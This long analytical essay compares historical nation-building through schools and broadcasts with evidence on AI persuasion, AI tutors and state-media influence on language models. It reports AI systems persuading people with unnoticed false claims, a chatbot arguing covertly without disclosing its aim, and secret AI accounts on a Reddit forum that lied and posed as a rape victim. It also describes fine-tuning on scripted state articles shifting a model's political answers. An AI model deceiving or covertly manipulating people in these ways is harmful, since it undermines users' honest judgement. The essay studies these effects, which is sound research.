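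Parents do not seem to explain the result, which was similar whether or not they favoured independence. Hong and Lyu think the lessons made students more curious about who they were. Those who had studied the new curriculum were more likely to consider identity an important issue, followed more news about both Taiwan and China, and held more moderate views about relations with the mainland. This resembles tuning out but was milder, because the students accepted much of what the school taught and then added to it. A government that controlled the news as well as the textbooks might have had a different result.

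In 2012 Hong Kong's government planned to make a subject called "moral and national education" compulsory, to strengthen pupils' attachment to China. Students, parents and teachers turned out in the streets to protest, which led the government to shelve the plan before the lessons could have any effect.

The victory did not last. According to the Global Taiwan Institute's *The Legacy of 228* (2022), the Chinese Communist Party tried again to introduce patriotic education in Hong Kong in 2019 and 2020, and succeeded. A government that can suppress protest can get its lessons into schools, though pupils may still ignore them. The institute also cites the scholar Wang Zheng, who believes that a similar campaign on the mainland from 1991 helped reverse the liberal mood behind the 1989 protests. Mainland pupils had few other sources of information, but China's economy also grew rapidly in those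 years, which could have won the party support even without the lessons.

### Conditions for success

Fouka concludes that schools build nations more successfully when assimilation is attainable, when education and the majority's identity bring rewards, and when the state punishes refusal. The research on broadcasts, ceremonies and military service suggests several other conditions. The ratings in the table are judgments about how many good studies support each condition and how well it explains the failures.

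| Condition | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood | Fourth of July celebrations, Nazi schooling and Tanzania's political lessons had more lasting effects on children than on adults | Spanish conscripts changed as young adults | Strong |
| Closeness to existing identities | Nazi schools and radio had most effect where anti-Semitism was already common | German-Americans were culturally close to other Americans, but the ban on German backfired | Strong for existing sympathies, weak for cultural similarity |
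| Little competition | Radio hurt the Nazis when their opponents controlled it and helped them once they took it over | No study varied competition and nothing else | Moderate |
| Compliant teachers and elites | French schools changed speech more where local elites and priests supported the state | The comparisons divide an already small sample | Moderate |
| Long exposure | French took generations to spread through the countryside | The backlash in Ohio and Indiana was largest among men with the longest exposure to the ban | Moderate |
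| Material reward | French schools had more effect where education probably paid better | Catalan became more useful without making Spanish speakers feel Catalan | Moderate for language, weak for identity |
| Enforcement | Compulsory resettlement in Tanzania and strict rules in Rwanda accompanied real changes | Alsace-Lorraine had harsh enforcement and a lasting backlash | Weak |

Longer exposure to a policy seems to magnify its effects, including any backlash. Fouka cites research from Kenya which found that girls who received more education under a nationalist curriculum became more alienated from politics and, if anything, more attached to their tribe.

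Enforcement has the weakest support because it changes behaviour more reliably than feelings. A state can fill a classroom by fining parents, but the parents may come to see the school as an enemy. In Rwanda, feelings seem to have changed along with behaviour, but the government was offering an end to killing that had affected almost every family, whereas Ohio was taking away a language whose use harmed nobody.

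A state cannot easily remove every competing influence. It can close a rival newspaper, but parents still influence their children, and students in Taiwan looked for other accounts without their parents' encouragement. Competitors may also expand when the state does. In another chapter of Rohner and Zhuravskaya's edited collection, Samuel Bazzi, Masyhur Hilmy and Benjamin Marx describe how Indonesia's Islamic school sector responded to the growth of state schooling by opening new schools and setting itself apart from the state system.

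Cultural distance matters less than one might expect. Rohner and Zhuravskaya note that Bretons and Basques in France were historically as different from the French majority as Catalans and Basques were from the Spanish one, and lived in similarly concentrated areas. France turned most of its minorities into French speakers who felt French, while Spain still faces strong separatist movements. An easier population to work with therefore cannot explain France's greater success.

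## How far conversation with AI changes minds

Nation-builders had to work through teachers, officers and local notables, who could do the job badly or refuse to cooperate. A chatbot can argue with each person directly and answer objections at once. Experiments on tens of thousands of people have now tested how far such conversations change minds. Almost all of them measured opinions about policies, candidates or conspiracy theories, so they are only indirect evidence about loyalty.

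### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it, and then rated it again. Nobody told participants whether the partner was a person or an AI. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing these participants with others who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

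The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points, more than any group of humans did.

| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they raised agreement | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

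The experts had good reason to try hard, because the best could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies they expected to argue best and did about eight hours of paid research. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Yet none of the 275 laypeople and debaters clearly did better than the average AI. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

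The coaching gave debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims but became only one point more persuasive, a gain that could be due to chance.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Human canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. This shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they say, but giving away part of a £1 bonus is a very small sacrifice.

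### Why the AI won

The AI's main advantage was the amount it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg's team held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

The slower AI also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasiveness. That figure comes from only 13 group averages, and the researchers can't say why more claims help. Each claim may persuade the listener a little more, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to that listener. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

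An earlier, larger experiment found the same pattern. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues in more than 91,000 conversations in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025). They gave the models different instructions, such as to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which added 2.3 points compared with telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Giving the model information about the listener added only 0.4 points. A developer's choices in the later stages of training mattered more than the size of the model. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points, while training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6.

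These results are evidence against the common fear that AI will persuade people by working out each person's psychological weak points. But they come from short conversations with strangers, and a system that had talked with someone for years would have much more information about that person to use.

Telling a model to use facts does not always make it more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that such instructions made OpenAI's GPT-4.1 clearly less persuasive and gave no advantage on average. But all the models tested were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements. Support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents rose by about 20 percentage points after conversations with AI and by about 14 after a video advertisement.

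*Just the Facts* (2026) tested the importance of facts more directly, in experiments with people who believed conspiracy theories. Most of the AI's effect disappeared when researchers told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. An AI with no persuasive aim still reduced belief by 11.6 points when it could supply relevant facts and counterarguments, about as much as an AI that was trying to persuade.

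AI can change minds with false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it and was free to lie. The AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy. Later corrections reversed the effect. In the 2026 contest with debaters and canvassers, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether the listener felt lied to. Persuading people with falsehoods they don't notice is manipulation, even if the conversation feels like a reasoned discussion.

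Researchers disagree about how much conversation adds. In the study of 19 models, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, about two thirds of the 9.0 points from a conversation with it. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that a six-turn conversation with the older GPT-4 was no more persuasive than a single generic message. If most of the effect comes from reading good arguments, conversational AI is more like a well-written pamphlet than a new kind of influence.

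### How long the effects last

Several teams have followed up with their participants. In the study of 19 models, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether AI could persuade voters during election campaigns. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024, according to Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. The team ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. The American conversations lasted about six minutes and moved support by nearly four points out of a hundred, and about a third of that shift remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade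 them, so the effects may differ in a real campaign, according to Nature Asia (2025).

In the longest follow-up, from the 2026 contest, 2,782 participants rated the same proposals again five to ten months after the conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

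Opinion therefore seems to slip back quickly at first and then more slowly. If about 40 percent of the effect survived each month, the share left after ten months would be

0.4^10 ≈ 0.0001, or about 0.01 percent

About 14 percent of the change remained. This figure comes from comparing two studies that used different models and issues, but it suggests that a small part of the change can last.

Even so, most of the effect had gone within a year. By contrast, nearly four fifths of the effect of a dry Fourth of July on adults' party identification would remain after ten months, and Spanish conscripts still felt the effect of serving in another region after twenty-five years. No one has followed the participants in an AI experiment for anywhere near that long. A single fifteen-minute conversation is also far shorter than nine months in a barracks, and repeated conversations might have effects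 that last longer or build up.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

The best test of repeated exposure so far found very little effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group received a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The other two groups received an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation with an AI.

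Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers are spread. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. When people were simply asked whether they supported the policy, the covert argument shifted support by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

The covert chatbot could argue its case only when the subject came up. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals and fix spreadsheets may rarely mention economic policy, so the effect may have been small because the subject seldom arose rather than because the arguments were weak. A covert persuader also has to avoid the most effective method, making many claims in quick succession, because that would give it away. Both constraints would also hinder anyone trying to influence the public in secret outside the experiment.

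Kalla and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots cannot force anyone to sit through an openly persuasive conversation. They are probably right about campaigns that have to find willing listeners. But the open conversation came at the end of the experiment, so its effect had less time to fade. If it faded to about 14 percent of its original size, as in the 2026 contest, the remaining effect would be about 0.05 standard deviations (0.36 × 0.14), not much more than the covert chatbot's.

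If a company could move all its users by one point, it might change public opinion more than a campaign that moved a few hundred people by 21 points. The experiment is only weak evidence that a company could do this, because an effect of 0.034 is hard to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size.

### Chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns for the American midterm elections of November 2026 tried persuasive AI on voters who were not paid to listen. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes systems that hold thousands of text conversations a day, using material the campaign has approved. WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* reported in July that it was hard to tell how many campaigns were using such systems, and that people in the industry disagreed about whether they would help.

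Most voters did not reply. The researcher Karthik Tadepalli reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that 1.7 percent of the voters one campaign targeted responded to its chatbot, and that 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters targeted, this gives

100,000 × 0.017 = 1,700 replies

1,700 × 0.10 to 0.20 = 170 to 340 people who stayed

If these people were as easy to persuade as those in the open conversation about economic policy, which raised support by 21 percentage points, the campaign would gain 36 to 71 supporters per 100,000 voters. People can also change their minds in less than an hour, but even if all 1,700 who replied were equally persuadable, the campaign would gain only about 357 supporters. That could still decide an extremely close race if the conversations took place shortly before the vote.

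Other figures suggest that this reply rate was not unusually low. Before Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, a group supporting the candidate Chris Taylor used an AI assistant to text undecided voters. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that it messaged more than 1.1 million people and just over 10,000 responded, or about 0.9 percent. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* ("AI persuades by flooding you, not by understanding you", 2026) reports that only 73 of 8,000 people, also about 0.9 percent, were willing to discuss politics with an AI.

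Tadepalli concludes from the election results that AI-generated advertisements did not change many minds. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on them, and Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of that. If the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is weaker evidence than the reply rates. Polls go wrong for many reasons, and Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. Campaign advertisements made with AI also cannot answer a voter's objections. A few dozen extra supporters per 100,000 voters would be impossible to detect in a national result. The midterms show that few people listened to persuasive chatbots, but little about whether those who did changed their minds.

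### The dispute over laboratory results

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that AI is persuasive but calls this the "easy" part. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he argues that getting people's attention is harder, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, a campaign would spend $48 to $75 per voter persuaded with AI, against $100 with traditional methods. That saving is useful but would hardly transform politics.

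Tadepalli goes further, arguing that persuasion in experiments does not translate into persuasion in the world. Participants have agreed to give the AI their attention, and he thinks their willingness to take part suggests they don't hold their beliefs very strongly. He also points to covert operations run from Russia, China and Iran. None of the five operations described in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads, and some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

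In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) defines persuasion more widely, to include building relationships, creating common knowledge and inventing new ideologies. These are closer to what nation-builders did than winning a debate about one policy is. By this standard, Linch places current AI somewhere between the typical person and the typical professional. Linch also thinks Hackenburg's team overstated the charity result, because people may decide differently about donations larger than a fraction of a pound.

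Linch gives real-world impressions more weight than the experiments. This is reasonable for public campaigns, which leave visible results, but less so for private conversations, because someone persuaded by a chatbot may not tell anyone or even remember where the idea came from.

Linch also describes the best evidence against Tadepalli's conclusion. Researchers in Zurich secretly used AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to challenge them. The accounts changed minds more successfully than about 98 percent of human users. They also lied freely, and one pretended to be a victim of rape. The researchers scrapped the study after a public outcry. The study took place in the real world, and its targets did not know they were talking to an AI, but they had come to the forum for an argument.

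The disagreement is therefore mainly about how often people will listen. AI persuades well when someone is willing to read what it writes, and campaigns that text strangers seldom find such people. Hackenburg and his colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. Those who control a popular chatbot do not need to compete for attention as a campaign does. The covert experiment suggests that this access gives them less influence than it appears to, at least for one economic policy over eight weeks.

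### Opinions and attachment to a group

People may change an opinion without changing how they feel about any group. In two experiments with 3,681 Americans, Argyle's team had GPT-4 argue against participants' views on immigration or on the role of teachers' personal politics in schools. Opinions moved 2.5 to 4 points towards the other side. But participants came to see their opponents as more reasonable or more worthy of respect only in the conversations about schools, perhaps because the AI often used tolerance as an argument in them.

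Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) found almost the reverse in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*. They had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans talk briefly with a chatbot that posed as a supporter of one of the parties and either agreed or disagreed with them. Participants' own opinions hardly changed, but their feelings about the parties did. A chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them made them about 2 points cooler towards that party, while one from the other party that agreed with them made them about 4 points warmer towards the other party.

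Of everything the AI experiments measured, these feelings come closest to group loyalty. The effects on warmth had disappeared when 1,627 of the participants answered a similar survey at least four weeks later. The one lasting effect was that people whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them still saw their views as further from their party's.

The experiment was also better suited to detecting a loss of party loyalty than a gain. Kim and colleagues compared every group with people who had talked to an agreeable chatbot from their own party, rather than with people who had no political conversation, so they could not tell whether that chatbot strengthened party loyalty.

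*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* directly tested whether AI could strengthen people's convictions. It had 1,968 people discuss issues such as housing and immigration with GPT-4, which tried either to strengthen or to weaken their views. GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in their views, with effects lasting up to 21 days, but did not measurably increase anyone's confidence.

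In Lin's election experiments, by contrast, chatbots strengthened support among people who already preferred the candidate, though they had more effect on opponents, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*. The effect on supporters may be smaller partly because of the scale, since someone who already gives a candidate 95 points out of 100 can rise by only 5. Liking a candidate more is also not the same as being surer of a belief. So AI can probably reinforce views to some extent, but there is better evidence that it can weaken them.

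If this pattern also holds for loyalties, AI would be better at loosening old attachments than at creating new ones. That would help a government like Rwanda's weaken ethnic identities, but not replace them with a national one.

An AI's position as an outsider may have a similar effect. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing argument, and less hostile to the other side, when they believed an AI had written the argument. They may have been less defensive because the message did not seem to come from a political opponent. A persuader who belongs to no group can reduce hostility between groups, but cannot bond with a listener over shared membership, as a fellow soldier can.

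The AI's most successful method, packing a conversation with information, also seems better suited to changing opinions than to building loyalties. Thirty-seven claims about a tax proposal can leave a listener unable to answer, but it is less obvious what claims would make someone willing to fight for a country. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that conversations packed with information are less effective at getting people to take political action.

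No known experiment has tested whether conversation with AI can make people more or less loyal to a nation. Studies of AI persuasion have measured outcomes such as opinions, confidence, warmth towards parties, purchases, petition signatures and donations. The longest follow-up came about ten months after the conversations.

A proper test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could randomly assign people to months of conversations about their country's history, with comparison groups that read the same material or talked about something else. They could borrow measures of behaviour from the study of the museum tour in Puebla, such as whether people sign up as possible blood donors. They would then need to find the same people several years later, when loyalty might require some sacrifice.

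## Whether AI could take over the work of schools and broadcasters

The law requires children to attend school for years, so schools, unlike campaigns that text strangers, do not have to look for an audience. An AI tutor that taught even part of the school day would have the kind of audience that nation-builders had and political chatbots lack.

### What AI could add to nation-building

Fouka and Reich expect AI to make nation-building through schools more productive, though they describe their argument as speculation. They expect this partly because AI makes lessons cheaper to write. Governments have mostly confined the national story to history, geography, literature and civics, but a ministry could use AI to work it into arithmetic problems and quizzes. AI could also create exercises that let pupils experience a message firsthand. A Marxist experiment in Finland divided children into "rich"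 and "poor", gave the poor worse lunches and made them build slum housing at recess. Few schools have the staff time for such exercises. With AI, a central department could produce simulated negotiations or conversations with historical figures and send them to every classroom.

AI can also adapt lessons to each pupil. In Ghana, pupils with access to an AI maths tutor on WhatsApp that matched their level and pace made significantly faster progress. Fouka and Reich think the same approach could teach a national language, or explain a country's courts and elections to newly arrived children from countries with very different ones. A government could tailor the message too, giving minority and majority pupils different accounts of the nation. It could concentrate on pupils whose values it considers lacking, or on those most likely to accept what it teaches.

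The persuasion experiments suggest that tailoring the message would add little. For now, teaching a child at the right level probably brings a larger gain.

Past governments seldom learned which of their policies worked, because they changed the textbooks, teachers and language all at once. An AI system that taught hundreds of thousands of pupils could try many versions of a lesson and compare the results. Fouka and Reich suggest that AI could also choose which pupils to put in a team so that children from different groups get along. This may be the most promising idea, given how much friendships seem to have mattered among Spanish conscripts, although the AI would be arranging contact between people rather than persuading them.

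AI might also make governments less dependent on teachers. Finnish teachers blocked a plan to give the Marxist course to ninth-graders. Blocking it would have been harder if the lessons had gone straight to pupils' screens.

Fouka and Reich nevertheless expect the biggest effect to be indirect. If AI improves schooling, especially in countries where schools are poor, it will strengthen the ways schools already make people feel part of one nation. It could also narrow the education gaps that help keep ethnic or religious groups apart. A government would not need to put propaganda in the lessons to get this benefit.

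### Why identity is harder to teach than mathematics

A maths tutor can learn from whether pupils get the right answer, but a feeling of belonging can't be checked that way, so researchers have measured it indirectly. In Rwanda they recorded which faces people confused, and in Puebla they recorded whether pupils spent prize money on Mexican art. A ministry could hardly repeat such tests every week with a million children, and Fouka and Reich think this will limit what it can learn.

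The ministry would be tempted to measure loyalty with something easier, such as survey questions or essays about the nation. It would then be using the AI to find lessons that produce approved answers, while pupils learned to give those answers to stay out of trouble. If the government punished wrong answers, the data would be least reliable where officials most wanted the truth. Enlistment or draft-dodging would be better evidence, but a ministry teaching ten-year-olds would have to wait about a decade for it.

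Personal lessons also work against the common experience that helped schools build nations. Fouka and Reich warn that giving different groups different material may draw attention to their differences. A minority child who learns from classmates that they were taught a different version of the country's history may trust neither version.

A ministry could avoid most of this by telling everyone the same story and varying only the language and pace. It would give up tailored persuasion, which seems to be worth little.

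### AI tutors in Estonia and El Salvador

Estonia gave nearly 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11 free access to ChatGPT, according to PCWPlus' *Ingyenes ChatGPT hozzáférést biztosít húszezer diáknak Észtország*. Fàbregas Gomis' *Un ChatGPT que fa preguntes* (2026) describes a version that asks pupils questions, which upper secondary schools have also piloted. The national programme, AI Leap, is a partnership between the state and private companies and expanded to vocational schools this autumn, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026).

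Estonian pupils' experience of the programme has varied between schools. An interviewer who spoke to 22 pupils and 11 teachers at five schools for Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026) was most surprised by the differences between them. At some schools, people did not even know how to create an account. The University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics has independently analysed the programme's risks, covering teaching, the use of data and the role of technology companies. AI Leap summarises the analysis on its website.

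El Salvador's plans are larger and more centralised. In December 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI (2025) announced an agreement with the government to bring its chatbot Grok to more than 5,000 public schools and over a million students within two years. The company promised tutoring that follows the curriculum and adjusts to each student, and said it would develop the system with the government. The education ministry has also planned a new curriculum, six million new textbooks, training for 46,000 teachers and access through government-issued devices, according to El Salvador Info's *El Salvador’s Education Ministry Confirms AI Integration*.

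By September 2026, AI tutors had reached more than 1,000 schools in El Salvador, according to President Nayib Bukele, who said they would be in all public schools within 18 months (Minero, 2026, *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel*). In a pilot at 171 schools, students' scores in reading, maths and science were close to the German and Swedish averages. The World Bank cautioned that these schools do not represent the whole country. *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (El Salvador in English, 2026) reports that the pilot also included teacher training, new materials and better internet connections, and that its AI tools came from xAI and two other suppliers. Bukele has said that the tutors alone do not explain the scores.

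These tests covered school subjects, so they don't show whether the tutors affect national identity. But El Salvador's government now has a say in the curriculum, the textbooks, the devices and the tutor, all of which a government would want to influence if it were trying to build a nation.

### Whether AI can meet the historical conditions

Earlier nation-building worked best under certain conditions, one of which was a young audience. AI can reach children if schools let it. In March, the World Bank (2026) approved a programme to improve learning and bring technology into El Salvador's public schools in grades 2 to 11. Those grades include the ages when Fourth of July celebrations had lasting effects. Estonia started with much older pupils. The persuasion experiments tested adults, so they can't show how much an AI tutor would influence an eight-year-old.

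AI can remove one cause of backlash, though it cannot make a message closer to what people already believe. In Tornedalen and Ohio, the state tried to build national feeling by taking away a language. An AI tutor could tell the national story in Finnish or German as easily as in Swedish or English. But pupils would then lose practice in the national language, the kind of practice that made French useful to a Breton farmer, so a government would have to choose between their goodwill and a common language.

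AI also does not remove competitors. Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026) reports that 90 percent of Estonian upper secondary pupils surveyed in early 2024 had already used AI for their studies. The state had not yet given them any. A pupil who doubts the official tutor can ask a different chatbot, unless the government blocks it.

AI's clearest advantage is that it could bypass uncooperative teachers, but neither country has yet tried to do without teachers. Teacher attendance rose in El Salvador's pilot, according to El Salvador in English, so pupils probably saw more of their teachers. A government that did replace teachers would depend on its software supplier instead, and a single company can change or withdraw its product overnight more easily than thousands of teachers can coordinate a refusal.

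The material rewards of schooling depend mostly on the world outside school. Fouka and Reich argue that parents will put up with lessons they dislike if schooling brings material benefits, and that AI can make lessons more engaging. They also cite research from Germany, where immigrant pupils became more trusting and cooperative after a reform gave them citizenship at birth. An AI tutor can help a child pass an exam, but it can't offer citizenship or a civil service job. If AI also makes educated workers less valuable, as some economists fear, parents will have less reason to tolerate what schools teach.

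AI would make enforcement easier. El Salvador's system already tracks pupils' learning in real time, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026), and a ministry could use the same kind of data to see who skips the patriotic lessons. But enforcement is the condition with the weakest support, and pupils who know that the AI tutor monitors them have another reason to hide what they think.

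### The exposure gap

The remaining condition is long exposure. Six years of school, with 180 five-hour days a year, come to

6 × 180 × 5 = 5,400 hours

The conversations in the contest with debaters and canvassers lasted about 14 minutes, so six years of school last about 23,000 times as long (5,400 hours × 60 / 14). School would not have 23,000 times the influence, because pupils spend most of those hours learning things like spelling and fractions or not paying attention, and a person's agreement with a policy can't keep rising by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Still, the difference in time is so large that a weak effect from one conversation is little evidence of what years of them would do.

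Daily use of an ordinary assistant does not close the gap. Someone who uses one for half an hour a day spends about 183 hours a year with it, and would need almost 30 years to reach 5,400 hours. Most of that time goes on recipes, emails and spreadsheets. If 2 percent of the 183 hours touched on politics or the nation, the user would get less than four hours of it a year, compared with 72 hours for a pupil who has two hours of history and civics a week.

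A school tutor comes much closer. One hour each school day for six years adds up to 1,080 hours, a fifth of the total, and the ministry could decide what the tutor teaches in every hour.

Shorter exposure can also matter when it is intense. The tour in Puebla changed how pupils described themselves, though it lasted only about five hours, as long as about 21 of the 14-minute conversations. But half an hour with an assistant is very different from an outing with classmates.

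### Content rules and national models

A government can influence an AI by regulating what it may say. China's rules for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes these rules as an extension of the country's digital censorship, under which companies must restrict politically sensitive content.

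Censorship alone is a poor way to build loyalty, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss a massacre gives no one a reason to love the government. Telling the story in the state's terms is closer to what textbooks did. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a shift from refusal to the state's version of events in Chinese models that interpret images.

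Governments elsewhere may want models of their own. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* finds that few economies can build the most advanced models, but that adapting an existing one costs far less than building one from scratch. Most national models will therefore probably be adapted from foreign ones, and may inherit some of their opinions. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* finds that models' ratings of political figures vary with the language of the question and the developer's region. Region matters partly because it affects the training data and the rules for moderating answers.

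### How state media gets into foreign models

Governments also influence models they neither own nor regulate. AI companies train models on huge collections of web text, and state media is plentiful and usually free online. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this process in six studies, five of them about China.

They first searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for passages that closely matched articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents matched. That is 1.64 percent of the total, but around 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning particular political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the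 matching text had spread to other parts of the web before it was collected.

Companies don't publish their training data, so the researchers gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive state media phrases. The models completed between 3 and 10 percent of the phrases correctly, which suggests those phrases were in their training data.

The researchers tested whether such text changes a model's answers by giving extra training to Llama 2, which anyone can download. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. Training on 64,000 scripted articles changed the model's description of China from an autocracy to a democracy.

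The researchers then asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese one more favourable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was about 50 percent, as expected by chance. Across 37 countries, models tended to give more favourable answers about a government in the country's own language where the press was less free. The researchers report the same pattern in a newer model, GPT-5.5, in an article for the political science site Good Authority.

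Chinese speakers may write more warmly about China with or without state control, and the comparison between countries shows only a correlation. The Llama 2 experiment is the best reason to think state media itself matters, although commercial companies may train their models quite differently.

Small languages are probably the most exposed. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which draws on 118 million state media articles, finds that state media makes up as much as 17.8 percent of web data in Uyghur, the language of a mostly Muslim minority in western China. A model has little other Uyghur text to learn from, and minorities of this kind are often the people nation-builders have most wanted to change. The paper also finds that state media affects answers when a model looks up articles before replying, so removing it from the training data would not end its influence.

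A model made under the state's own rules can be more biased. Solomon Messing, one of Waight's co-authors, writes on solomonmg that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China of nine current models in both English and Chinese.

### Influence on answers and influence on users

All of this evidence concerns what models write. Waight and colleagues come closest to ordinary use by testing questions about Xi Jinping and the Communist Party that people had asked in ChatGPT conversations and on two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The answers in Chinese were again more favourable. People who ask such questions therefore probably get answers that lean towards the government, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone's opinion changed.

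The 75.3 percent figure also measures how often the Chinese answer was more favourable than the English one, not by how much. If every Chinese answer were very slightly more favourable, the figure could be even higher and readers might not notice the difference. Many readers of Chinese already live with state media, so they may learn nothing new from a chatbot that repeats it. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models the researchers tested, do not officially offer them in mainland China.

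Waight's team worries that chatbots could make propaganda more persuasive by hiding its source. This is plausible, because listeners who recognised a hostile source sometimes reacted against it, as Croatian villagers apparently did with Serbian radio. But a slanted answer given privately, with no visible source, lacks the official backing and common knowledge that probably helped RTLM.

There is therefore good evidence that a model's answers can be slanted, but the evidence that slanted answers influence users comes only by analogy with the persuasion experiments. In those experiments, models argued a case at length, and most of the effect soon faded. Neither kind of research has found that a slanted model made anyone more loyal to a state.

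### One ministry tutor or ten competing tutors

Imagine two countries that differ only in their AI tutors. In Arden, every pupil uses the same tutor, run by the education ministry. In Brell, families choose among ten tutors from competing providers, and each tutor has a tenth of the pupils. Suppose any tutor can raise a pupil's attachment to whatever it promotes by 5 points on a 100-point scale.

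In Arden, attachment to the nation rises by 5 points. In Brell, suppose that seven tutors promote the nation and three promote a regional identity at its expense. The average change in attachment to the nation is then

(7 × 5 − 3 × 5) / 10 = 2 points

Competition has removed more than half of the effect, but it has also opened a 10-point gap between pupils with the two kinds of tutor. Parents would probably choose tutors they agree with, so the gap would deepen existing divisions. In Indonesia, national identity was weaker in villages split between a few large groups, and Brell could become like those villages.

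Arden also has more common knowledge. Any two of its pupils have had the same tutor, while two random pupils in Brell have only a one in ten chance of that. An Arden child can assume that strangers of the same age know the same heroes and songs. Much of this advantage disappears if the ministry personalises the story.

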